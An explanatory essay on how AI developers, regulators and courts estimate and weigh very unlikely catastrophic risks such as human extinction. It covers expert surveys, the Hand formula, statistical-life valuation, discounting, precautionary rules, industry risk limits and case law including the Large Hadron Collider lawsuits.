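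A record without disasters is ordinary evidence that accidents killing 51 people are unlikely, but much weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that anyone able to look back will find that humanity has survived, whether the danger was small or humanity was very lucky.

### Asking experts

When data are lacking, assessors ask specialists. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They then discussed one another's reasons in a workshop and estimated again separately. This version of the Delphi method aims to reduce overconfidence, but experts can still make mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently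 without taking the baseline into account.

In biology, experts have to reason about attacks that nobody has attempted. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore recommends training participants to judge their own uncertainty and structuring their disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, they put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. These judgements support a case for safeguards but don't measure what the safeguards achieve.

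### Why the figures differ, and whether to average them

Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps explains some of this spread. If two experts differ by a factor of three on each of six steps, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of 729. Published probabilities of existential risk also differ partly because people define the outcome differently.

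*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may underestimate the risk because they haven't studied it, or people who already worry may be more likely to study it. A survey of AI researchers can't determine which explanation is correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that who responds and how a question is framed can change survey results substantially.

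How experts' estimates are averaged can matter as much as which experts are asked. If three experts put a risk at one in a hundred, one in ten thousand and one in a million, the median is one in ten thousand but the mean is about one in 300. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

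A mean is defensible for calculating expected loss if the experts answered the same question and the assessor has no reason to trust one more than another. Murray and colleagues gave their nine experts equal weight. Averaging is much harder to defend when experts fall into camps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. If half the experts say 0.01% and half say 20%, the average of about 10% matches no expert's estimate and hides what they disagree about. A company must still weigh the camps when deciding what to do, but it can report both figures and the weight it gave each.

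### When the analysis itself is wrong

A report that puts a disaster at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster only if its reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues add the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the risk is 10^-9 if the analysis is right and 10^-4 if it is wrong, and there is one chance in 1,000 that it is wrong:

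P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-4 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-7

The risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so refining the original calculation would barely change the answer.

Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals do, so a one in 1,000 chance of error is not a pessimistic assumption. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin got the age of the Earth wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software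 used different units. AI work contains slips too. Righetti's summary gives the rate at which attackers are stopped, one of his inputs, as about 33%, while his results tables give it as about 26% and reach the same totals.

An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it, so doubt raises the figure. Doubt about an estimate of 10% or 20% can raise or lower it, so the argument applies mainly to claims that a risk is very small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies it to a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10^-40 for the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva.

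Ord and colleagues admit that the hardest term to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is wrong. An opposing expert could choose a large number for it and make almost anything look dangerous. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil seems no riskier than holding it, because there is no plausible way that dropping it could destroy the world. A lawyer can likewise ask the opposing expert for a plausible mechanism. A company's best protection is a second analysis that relies on different assumptions, because both would have to be wrong to leave the company without a sound argument.

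### False precision

Many people would rather not put numbers on such risks. A judge who reads "0.15%" may take it for a measurement, although it rests on one researcher's judgement of six uncertain factors. Even the researchers who build these models warn against relying on the exact results.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough, contested probabilities are normal in risk management and unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty, since "remote" can mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

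The reply justifies using numerical estimates, but not very precise ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards accept qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures. A company with little evidence can give a range, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year", and explain why it chose that range.

### What the legal file should record

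A regulator or an opposing lawyer may read the file years later, when the people who made the estimate have left. The file should therefore define the scenario by its cause, the harm, the period and the AI system involved, and list what the scenario excludes. It should give the source of each input and mark each as a measurement or a judgement. It should also include low, central and high estimates, and specify whether the central estimate is a mean or a median and whether it assumes working safeguards.

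The file should include any dissenting estimate and the dissenter's reasons. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate was 0.3%, but about a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 1% or more, which would be lost if only the median were recorded. The file should also list the version of the model tested alongside the date, since a new version can make an estimate obsolete within months.

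The file should also list the events that require a new estimate, such as a more capable model, a near miss, a failed safeguard, a newly discovered error or a relevant trial. After the novice trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which may partly explain why their answers moved closer together. Forecasters also gave estimates for the case where a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median rose to 0.7%. A company can also write down in advance which results would change its estimate, and by how much.

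## Deciding how much precaution a very unlikely disaster justifies

An estimated probability doesn't tell a company whether a precaution is worth its cost. American negligence law has a formula for that, which comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose, so nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if:

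B < P × L

Some online copies of the judgment print the inequality sign the wrong way round, but Hand's wording makes the right direction clear. He put no numbers into the formula, and he did not limit the burden to money, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic. If a precaution lowers a risk without removing it, P has to be the reduction in probability.

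### The sum for human extinction

To use the formula for extinction, an analyst needs a value for L. US agencies start from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. For everyone alive:

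L = 8.2 billion × $14.2 million ≈ $1.16 × 10^17

Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on a precaution that removes the whole risk of extinction from its next model. The precaution breaks even at:

P = $10^9 ÷ ($1.16 × 10^17) ≈ 8.6 × 10^-9

That is about one chance in 116 million. If the precaution removes only a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a probability of 8.6 × 10^-8, or about one in 12 million.

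AI researchers' estimates are far higher. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, $1 billion would be worth spending if it removed one part in 5.8 million of the risk. For anyone who accepts such an estimate, the formula sets no practical limit on spending, because L is roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output. A 10% chance of losing L would justify spending a century's output. The formula can still rank precautions by how much risk each removes per dollar. For someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, the $1 billion would not be worth spending even if it removed the risk entirely.

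Multiplying $14.2 million by the world's population also applies that figure far beyond what it measures, which is what Americans would pay to reduce small risks to themselves. People in poorer countries would pay less because they have less, but few people would conclude that their deaths matter less. Other adjustments have little effect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its doubled value for a child's life in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), but even doubling the value for every child would raise L by less than a third.

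An agency may decline to use dollar values at all. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting money values on certain health benefits of its air pollution rules because it thought the values conveyed too much certainty, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). A regulator that did the same for extinction would still have to decide whether a precaution was worth $1 billion when a probability of 10^-8 gives 82 expected deaths and the actual number would be either zero or 8.2 billion.

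If a company that does this calculation is later sued, the opposing lawyer will probably read it to the jury. In experiments published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies for weighing lives against costs, including by awarding higher punitive damages. But a company with no record of its reasoning will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

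### Time, future people and forgone benefits

The break-even probability depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None: $1 billion removes the whole risk | 8.6 × 10^-9 |
| The precaution removes a tenth of the risk | 8.6 × 10^-8 |
| Only the 340 million US residents count | 2.1 × 10^-7 |
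| The disaster would come in 50 years, discounted at 3% | 3.8 × 10^-8 |
| The disaster would come in 50 years, discounted at 7% | 2.5 × 10^-7 |
| Future births count too, discounted at 3% | 5.6 × 10^-9 |
| 10^16 future people count, with no discounting | 7 × 10^-15 |
| The precaution also delays a treatment that would save 10,000 lives | 1.2 × 10^-6 |

Discounting gives later costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At 3% a year, a loss of $100 in 50 years counts as $23 today; at 7%, it counts as $3.40. The usual justification is that money invested now will grow and could buy more safety later. That argument is weak if the precaution is possible only now, for example before a developer releases a model it can't recall. The choice of rate matters much less for a disaster ten years away, because the break-even probability is 1.2 × 10^-8 at 3% and 1.7 × 10^-8 at 7%.

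The discount rate also determines how much future generations count. About 130 million babies are born each year. If extinction today ended all future births, and each counted at $14.2 million, including them at a 3% rate would raise L by only about half. Without discounting, future people outweigh everyone now alive. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10^16 more lives if its population stayed at a billion for a billion years. By that estimate, the developer should spend $1 billion to remove a risk of one in 140 trillion.

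Philosophers disagree about whether people who never come to exist lose anything. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. Those who count only harms to actual people would leave future births out of L. Courts and agencies have no agreed answer, so an analyst should show the result with and without those births.

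B should include forgone benefits, which can exceed the direct cost. If the precaution delays a medical model that would have saved 10,000 people, those lives are worth $142 billion at the same $14.2 million each, and the break-even probability rises about 140-fold. A precaution can also create a new risk of extinction. If a $1 billion precaution removes a one-in-100-million risk but adds an equal one by letting a careless rival release first, the total risk is unchanged.

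### What federal guidance now requires

Federal agencies compare the costs and benefits of rules using Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 edition told agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. A 2023 edition replaced these with a rate of 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172, as National Law Review reported. These lower rates would have given a distant catastrophe far more weight. President Trump ordered the 2023 edition revoked in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the budget office rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 edition in February 2025. The office's director, Russell Vought (2025), also brought back the 1992 version of a companion circular in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. EDGI's *Changes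 to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an objection that revoking the 2023 edition conflicts with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, but agencies are using the 2003 edition.

It has no separate method for catastrophic or existential risk. While the office was drafting the 2023 edition, LawAI, a legal research institute, asked it to make clear that important effects include catastrophic threats of very low likelihood, and to consider a minimum period for analysis. Graham and Noe (2026) note in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* that the 2003 text doesn't stop an agency from adding results at a discount rate that declines over time. Both served in the White House office that reviews regulations, and they expect future administrations to require several rates. The 2003 text also describes break-even analysis, the method in the $1 billion example,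 for benefits that an agency can't quantify. But it tells agencies to focus on US residents and report effects abroad separately, and in the example this raises the break-even probability 24-fold.

Court rulings give agencies another reason to weigh costs against benefits. Graham and Noe cite *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule isn't "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. They argue that courts will press agencies harder on costs and benefits now that *Loper Bright* (2024) has ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency that wrote a costly AI rule would therefore need to say how much it expected the rule to reduce risk, even if it could give only a range.

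### Posner and Weitzman

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied this kind of calculation to asteroids, pandemics, runaway technology and other threats in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered very conservative. Some people feared that a particle accelerator on Long Island might destroy the Earth, and he assumed a one in 10 million chance of this each year. That gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, enough to affect whether the experiments were worth running.

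Posner also worked backwards from spending to the probability it implies. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids. Dividing this by $600 trillion, his value for extinction, gives a probability of about one in 150 million. If the true yearly risk was higher and more money would have reduced it, NASA was probably spending too little. A general counsel can do the same with a safety budget and ask the company's researchers whether they believe the implied probability. The result depends on the value given to extinction. With Posner's figure, the developer's $1 billion breaks even at a probability of about one in 600,000 instead of one in 116 million. Posner knew that such values were contestable, and proposed looking for a range of spending where the benefits clearly exceed the costs.

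The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that for some disasters the sum has no finite answer. His dismal theorem assumes that the probabilities have a "fat tail", meaning they shrink slowly as outcomes get worse, and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. Weitzman showed that a fat tail can arise when people have to infer the range of possible outcomes from limited data.

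Suppose that each tenfold fall in people's remaining income is ten times less likely than the one before, but makes an extra dollar a hundred times more valuable. Each fall then adds ten times as much as the one before to the expected value of a dollar saved for the worst case, so the total grows without limit. On these assumptions, society should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst case.

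The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that the same assumptions imply society should pay any price to avert a tiny chance of a killer asteroid. Robert Pindyck showed in the same year that the infinite result disappears once the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling. With a ceiling, a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman accepted that some ceiling was necessary, but thought the answer would depend heavily on where an analyst set it. The example has a ceiling of $1.16 × 10^17. Without one, the formula could require the precaution at any probability above zero. The theorem is still a good reason not to leave the worst outcomes out of an average just because they are hard to estimate.

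### Pascal's mugging

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named an objection to all such calculations "Pascal's mugging". In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying, so the mugger raises the promised reward until its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet's contents. If Pascal decides only by multiplying probabilities by values, he has to hand over the wallet.

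A regulator could face the same problem. Suppose a campaigner claims that an accounting program has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity. Removing that risk is worth $116,000 if the regulator counts only people now alive, and $142 billion if it counts 10^16 future people, although nobody has offered any evidence for the claim. An opponent of regulation could just as easily claim that the rule itself has the same chance of causing extinction.

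One solution is to ignore probabilities below some floor, such as one in a billion. But a developer could then divide a risk of one in 10 million among 200 small releases, each below the floor. Another is to cap L, but then deaths beyond the cap would count for nothing. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that no tidy solution exists. They describe a series of gambles, each offering a slightly lower chance of a vastly greater good than the one before. Someone who accepts every trade ends up preferring a minute chance of something enormous to a near-certain good, but refusing any trade means turning down an immense gain to avoid a very small drop in probability.

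A court or agency can ask for a plausible mechanism and some evidence that the precaution would work, as Ord and colleagues suggest for claims of hidden danger. The mugging objection is strongest against arguments that combine tiny probabilities with astronomical numbers of future people. It doesn't rebut an argument that puts the risk from AI at 1% or 10%, because those probabilities aren't tiny. An opponent of that argument has to show that the estimate is wrong or that the precaution wouldn't help.

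### Sunstein's principle and maximin

Some rules give catastrophes more weight than the Hand formula does. Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulators to act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids every option, because precautions create risks of their own. Under a strong principle, the developer could neither release its model, because it might cause a disaster, nor delay it, because patients might die waiting for a treatment.

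In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Regulators should take expected losses seriously even when the worst case is very unlikely. They should also consider that a disaster that kills a thousand times as many people can be more than a thousand times as bad, because of its effects on the surviving society. They may also pay extra for a margin of safety, as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than the expected damage. If a regulator gave extinction double weight to provide this margin, the $1 billion precaution would break even at 4.3 × 10^-9 instead of 8.6 × 10^-9. Sunstein's principle doesn't fix the size of the margin, so two regulators could both follow it and disagree about the same precaution.

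Maximin is a stricter rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it suitable only in unusual conditions, such as when people have little basis for estimating probabilities and one option could lead to a result they can't accept. Sunstein has defended it for some catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided avoiding them doesn't cost too much.

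Maximin requires the precaution if it removes the whole risk, whether the probability is one in ten or one in a quadrillion. But if the precaution removes only a tenth of the risk, extinction is still the worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to spend the $1 billion, even at a 10% probability. Since most real precautions reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe without removing it, maximin is a poor rule for choosing among them.

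### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Safety regulators often set a limit on risk instead of comparing costs and benefits case by case. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

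Neither limit works for extinction. An aircraft that flew continuously for a year at the aviation limit would have about a one-in-114,000 chance of disaster. If an AI model had that yearly chance of killing everyone, the $1 billion precaution would be worth about $1 trillion. The British limit concerns the risk to one person, which is a reasonable measure for a power station that endangers its neighbours. But a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would also count as "broadly acceptable" for each person, even though it means 8,200 expected deaths a year.

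*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual risk and societal risk (the probability of an event that kills many people) to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, the limit for an accident that killed all 8.2 billion people on Earth would be about once in 800 billion years. British regulators have not proposed such a limit, and no test could show that an AI model met it.

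Aviation also has a rule that doesn't depend on probabilities, under which designers have to ensure that an aircraft would survive any single failure, however unlikely (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025). A similar rule for AI would require the $1 billion precaution if only one other safeguard stood between a model and catastrophe, but not if the model already had two independent safeguards. Following the rule would make the model seem safer than it was if safeguards treated as independent shared a weakness, for example if the same AI system both did the work and checked it.

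### As low as reasonably practicable

When a risk falls between its upper and lower limits, British safety law requires companies to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a mine worker's death. The employer must compare the risk with the cost, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must also prove the disproportion, whereas under the Hand formula the injured person normally has to show that the precaution was worthwhile.

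British guidance has no single figure for gross disproportion, but ten to one is a common upper value. At that ratio, a developer would have to spend the $1 billion once the probability of disaster reached 8.6 × 10^-10, or 8.6 × 10^-9 if the spending removed only a tenth of the risk. The test therefore favours safety but does not require unlimited spending. However, a company could meet the test and still impose a large risk if no practicable precaution existed, so the test also needs an upper limit on risk. It also relies on established good practice, and frontier AI is so new that developers have set most of that practice themselves.

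### Proposed limits for frontier AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that if society accepts a one-in-10-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The break-even probability in the example falls within that range. Unlike the Hand formula, though, a limit requires any developer who exceeds it to reduce the risk or stop, whether the precaution costs $1 billion or $10 trillion. Russell says that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Chief executives quoted in the article put the risk at 10 to 25%, which would be at least 10 million times the acceptable level, although their estimates give no period.

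*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes expressing a limit as probability multiplied by severity, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If such an attack caused $10 billion of damage, this limit would allow an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A single limit on the product can treat a fairly likely disaster the same as a much less likely but irreversible one. For example, a cap of 1,000 expected deaths a year permits either a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths or a one-in-8-million chance of extinction. Koessler and colleagues note that other industries more often set a separate probability limit for each level of severity, which lets a regulator be stricter about the largest harms.

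Many developers instead measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that they choose different baselines. If ten companies have equally dangerous models and each compares its own with the other nine, each can report that it adds almost nothing. Limiting each company's risk separately has a similar weakness, because the risks add up. Twenty developers with a risk of one in 200 million each would all meet Russell's looser limit, but together they would expose humanity to ten times that limit. A regulator would therefore have to set a limit on the industry's total risk and divide it among developers, as environmental regulators do with some pollutants.

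Even a government limit might not be strict. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, reducing the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These numbers are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but 40% is 40 million times Russell's looser limit.

The best reason for a limit is that a company sets it before it knows how dangerous its next model is or how much money a delay would cost. Koessler and colleagues add that this makes it harder to rationalise whatever risk the company finds. But they warn that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Expert estimates span a 200-fold range, so a developer could often find one below the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and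 relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. In the example, the developer would work out which capabilities could raise the risk above one in 100 million, and require the $1 billion precaution once tests found them.

Companies have been slow to set such limits. In early 2025 *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* reported that no AI developer had explicitly set one as a probability multiplied by severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider 3% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and criticised its references to an "acceptable" level of risk as vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' fuller frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. Governments have left the question open too. The EU AI Act requires measures proportionate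 to the severity and probability of systemic risks, but sets no maximum level of risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major jurisdiction had set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and called for public deliberation to choose them. Russell made a similar appeal to governments in an interview with NDTV. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit. An AI developer that sets its own is deciding how much risk everyone else will bear, so it should at least publish the number and state whether it applies to a year, a model or the whole company.

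## How courts and agencies have judged remote disasters before

Judges rarely calculate expected loss the way the Hand formula suggests. In the cases a lawyer would cite, they asked whether the defendant had a good reason to run a small risk, whether an agency had enough evidence to act on one, or whether the person suing had standing to sue. Most of these cases concern harms far smaller than extinction. A few people have sued to stop a particle accelerator they feared would destroy the Earth, but the courts dismissed their claims without deciding whether the machine was safe.

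### Small risks in negligence

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not negligent when a ball hit out of its ground struck Bessie Stone in the road. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground about six times in some 30 years, and the Lords held that a reasonable person could disregard so small a risk. Lord Reid said that the seriousness of the likely injury mattered as well as its probability. On his test, the club might have been liable for an equally unlikely accident if it could have killed a hundred people.

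*The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966) had the opposite outcome. A ship's crew let furnace oil escape into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. The trial judge found that the ship's engineers would have thought such a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, still held the ship's operator liable. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the great expense of removing it. The crew had no such reason, since the spill was illegal and wasted oil, and stopping it would have cost nothing.

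A court would probably compare releasing a useful AI model to playing cricket in *Bolton v Stone*, because people benefit from both, and omitting a cheap safeguard to the oil spill in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. If the alleged harm was extinction, the parties would mainly dispute whether the risk was real or far-fetched. The judge would have no record of past incidents to help decide, like the six balls hit out of the cricket club's ground.

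### What an agency must show before it regulates

The proof a regulator needs depends on the wording of its statute. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), manufacturers challenged an Environmental Protection Agency order to reduce lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency act against emissions that "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order five to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can justify regulation. The agency had no single figure for the probability and relied on studies that suggested harm without proving it.

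Wright limited this reasoning in a footnote citing an earlier ruling, which let nuclear regulators give only minimal attention to the worst class of reactor accident because it was so improbable. *Ethyl* therefore supports action against an unlikely catastrophe, but it doesn't set a minimum probability for acting. In 1977 Congress changed the wording to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Legislators could copy that phrase in an AI statute.

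The Supreme Court demanded more in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had lowered the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of workplace air to one. It had not estimated how many lives this would save, because it assumed that no level was safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that the agency first had to show a "significant" risk at the existing level. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might be. The agency could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The agency later estimated the deaths from benzene and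 adopted the same limit in 1987.

Stevens's examples concern the risk to one person, so a developer can't cite them to show that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is insignificant. But if Congress empowered an agency to regulate "significant" risks from AI, developers would use the Benzene case to demand an estimate of the risk. The agency would then have to defend its estimate even though experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

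### Worst cases in environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. From 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees these studies, required agencies that couldn't obtain essential information to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court applied the rule to a planned oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo.

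The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its worst-case analysis rule in 1986 because it thought the rule encouraged endless speculation. The replacement still covered low-probability catastrophes, but only if the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort and its effects on mule deer. It held that the National Environmental Policy Act had never required a worst-case analysis and that the act prohibits uninformed agency decisions but not unwise ones.

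In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency must examine both the probability and the consequences of a disaster, unless the probability is effectively zero. The court was reviewing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding that power stations could safely store spent fuel for 60 years after their licences expired. It set the finding aside because the Commission had considered how likely a fire in a storage pool was, but not what the fire would do. The Commission then prepared a full study, which the same court upheld in 2016.

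An agency can examine a possible disaster and still decide that it doesn't matter much. *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes a challenge to a California laboratory for work on dangerous pathogens. The department had considered that terrorists might attack the building, or that an outsider or employee might steal and release a pathogen. An appeals court found the department's assessment adequate.

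These duties have since weakened. In 2023 Congress amended NEPA to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and to exclude non-federal projects with minimal federal funding. In 2025 the Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the clause on improbable catastrophes, so a lawyer must now check each agency's own procedures. The Supreme Court also ruled that year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that judges must defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. Challengers can still cite *New York v. NRC*, which doesn't depend on the withdrawn clause, but an agency that explains why it treated a remote disaster briefly is now more likely to win.

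NEPA rarely applies to AI developers, because releasing a model without federal money or a federal permit involves no federal action. A data centre on federal land might need a study, but the study would more likely cover effects such as water use and emissions than what a model might do after training.

### The collider lawsuits

On 21 March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had no lawyer, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash subatomic particles together. They alleged that the collisions might destroy the Earth by converting it into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter; by creating a small black hole that would swallow it; or by producing magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that could start a runaway reaction. They gave the court no agreed probability of disaster and acknowledged that scientists had competing theories.

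The collider belonged to CERN, an organisation of 20 European states, but Sancho and Wagner sued in Hawaii and also named the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation as defendants. They argued that the two agencies should have prepared an environmental impact statement, the full study that NEPA requires for a "major Federal action". The government responded with a safety report in which CERN's own assessment group found "no basis for any concerns".

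In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the American contribution was too small to be a major federal action under NEPA. Chief Judge Helen Gillmor therefore didn't have to decide whether the report was right. The agencies had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and earlier courts had found 10% too little. They had helped build 38 of roughly 1,890 magnets. The United States could attend CERN council meetings but not vote. Gillmor also refused to apply the European precautionary principle because it was not part of US law. She wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but that NEPA did not provide a way to hold it in federal court.

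Wagner appealed. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed a brief for a group of physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, who feared that he had misread their earlier submission as support. The brief argued that his claim was speculative and that withdrawing the American money would not stop the project. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal for a different reason. It held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court, because he had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm". The court also reasoned that the agencies' failure to write a statement would not cause the Earth's destruction, and that no order against them would stop CERN, which Wagner had never properly served with the lawsuit. The court did not publish the decision as precedent, so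 later courts need not follow it.

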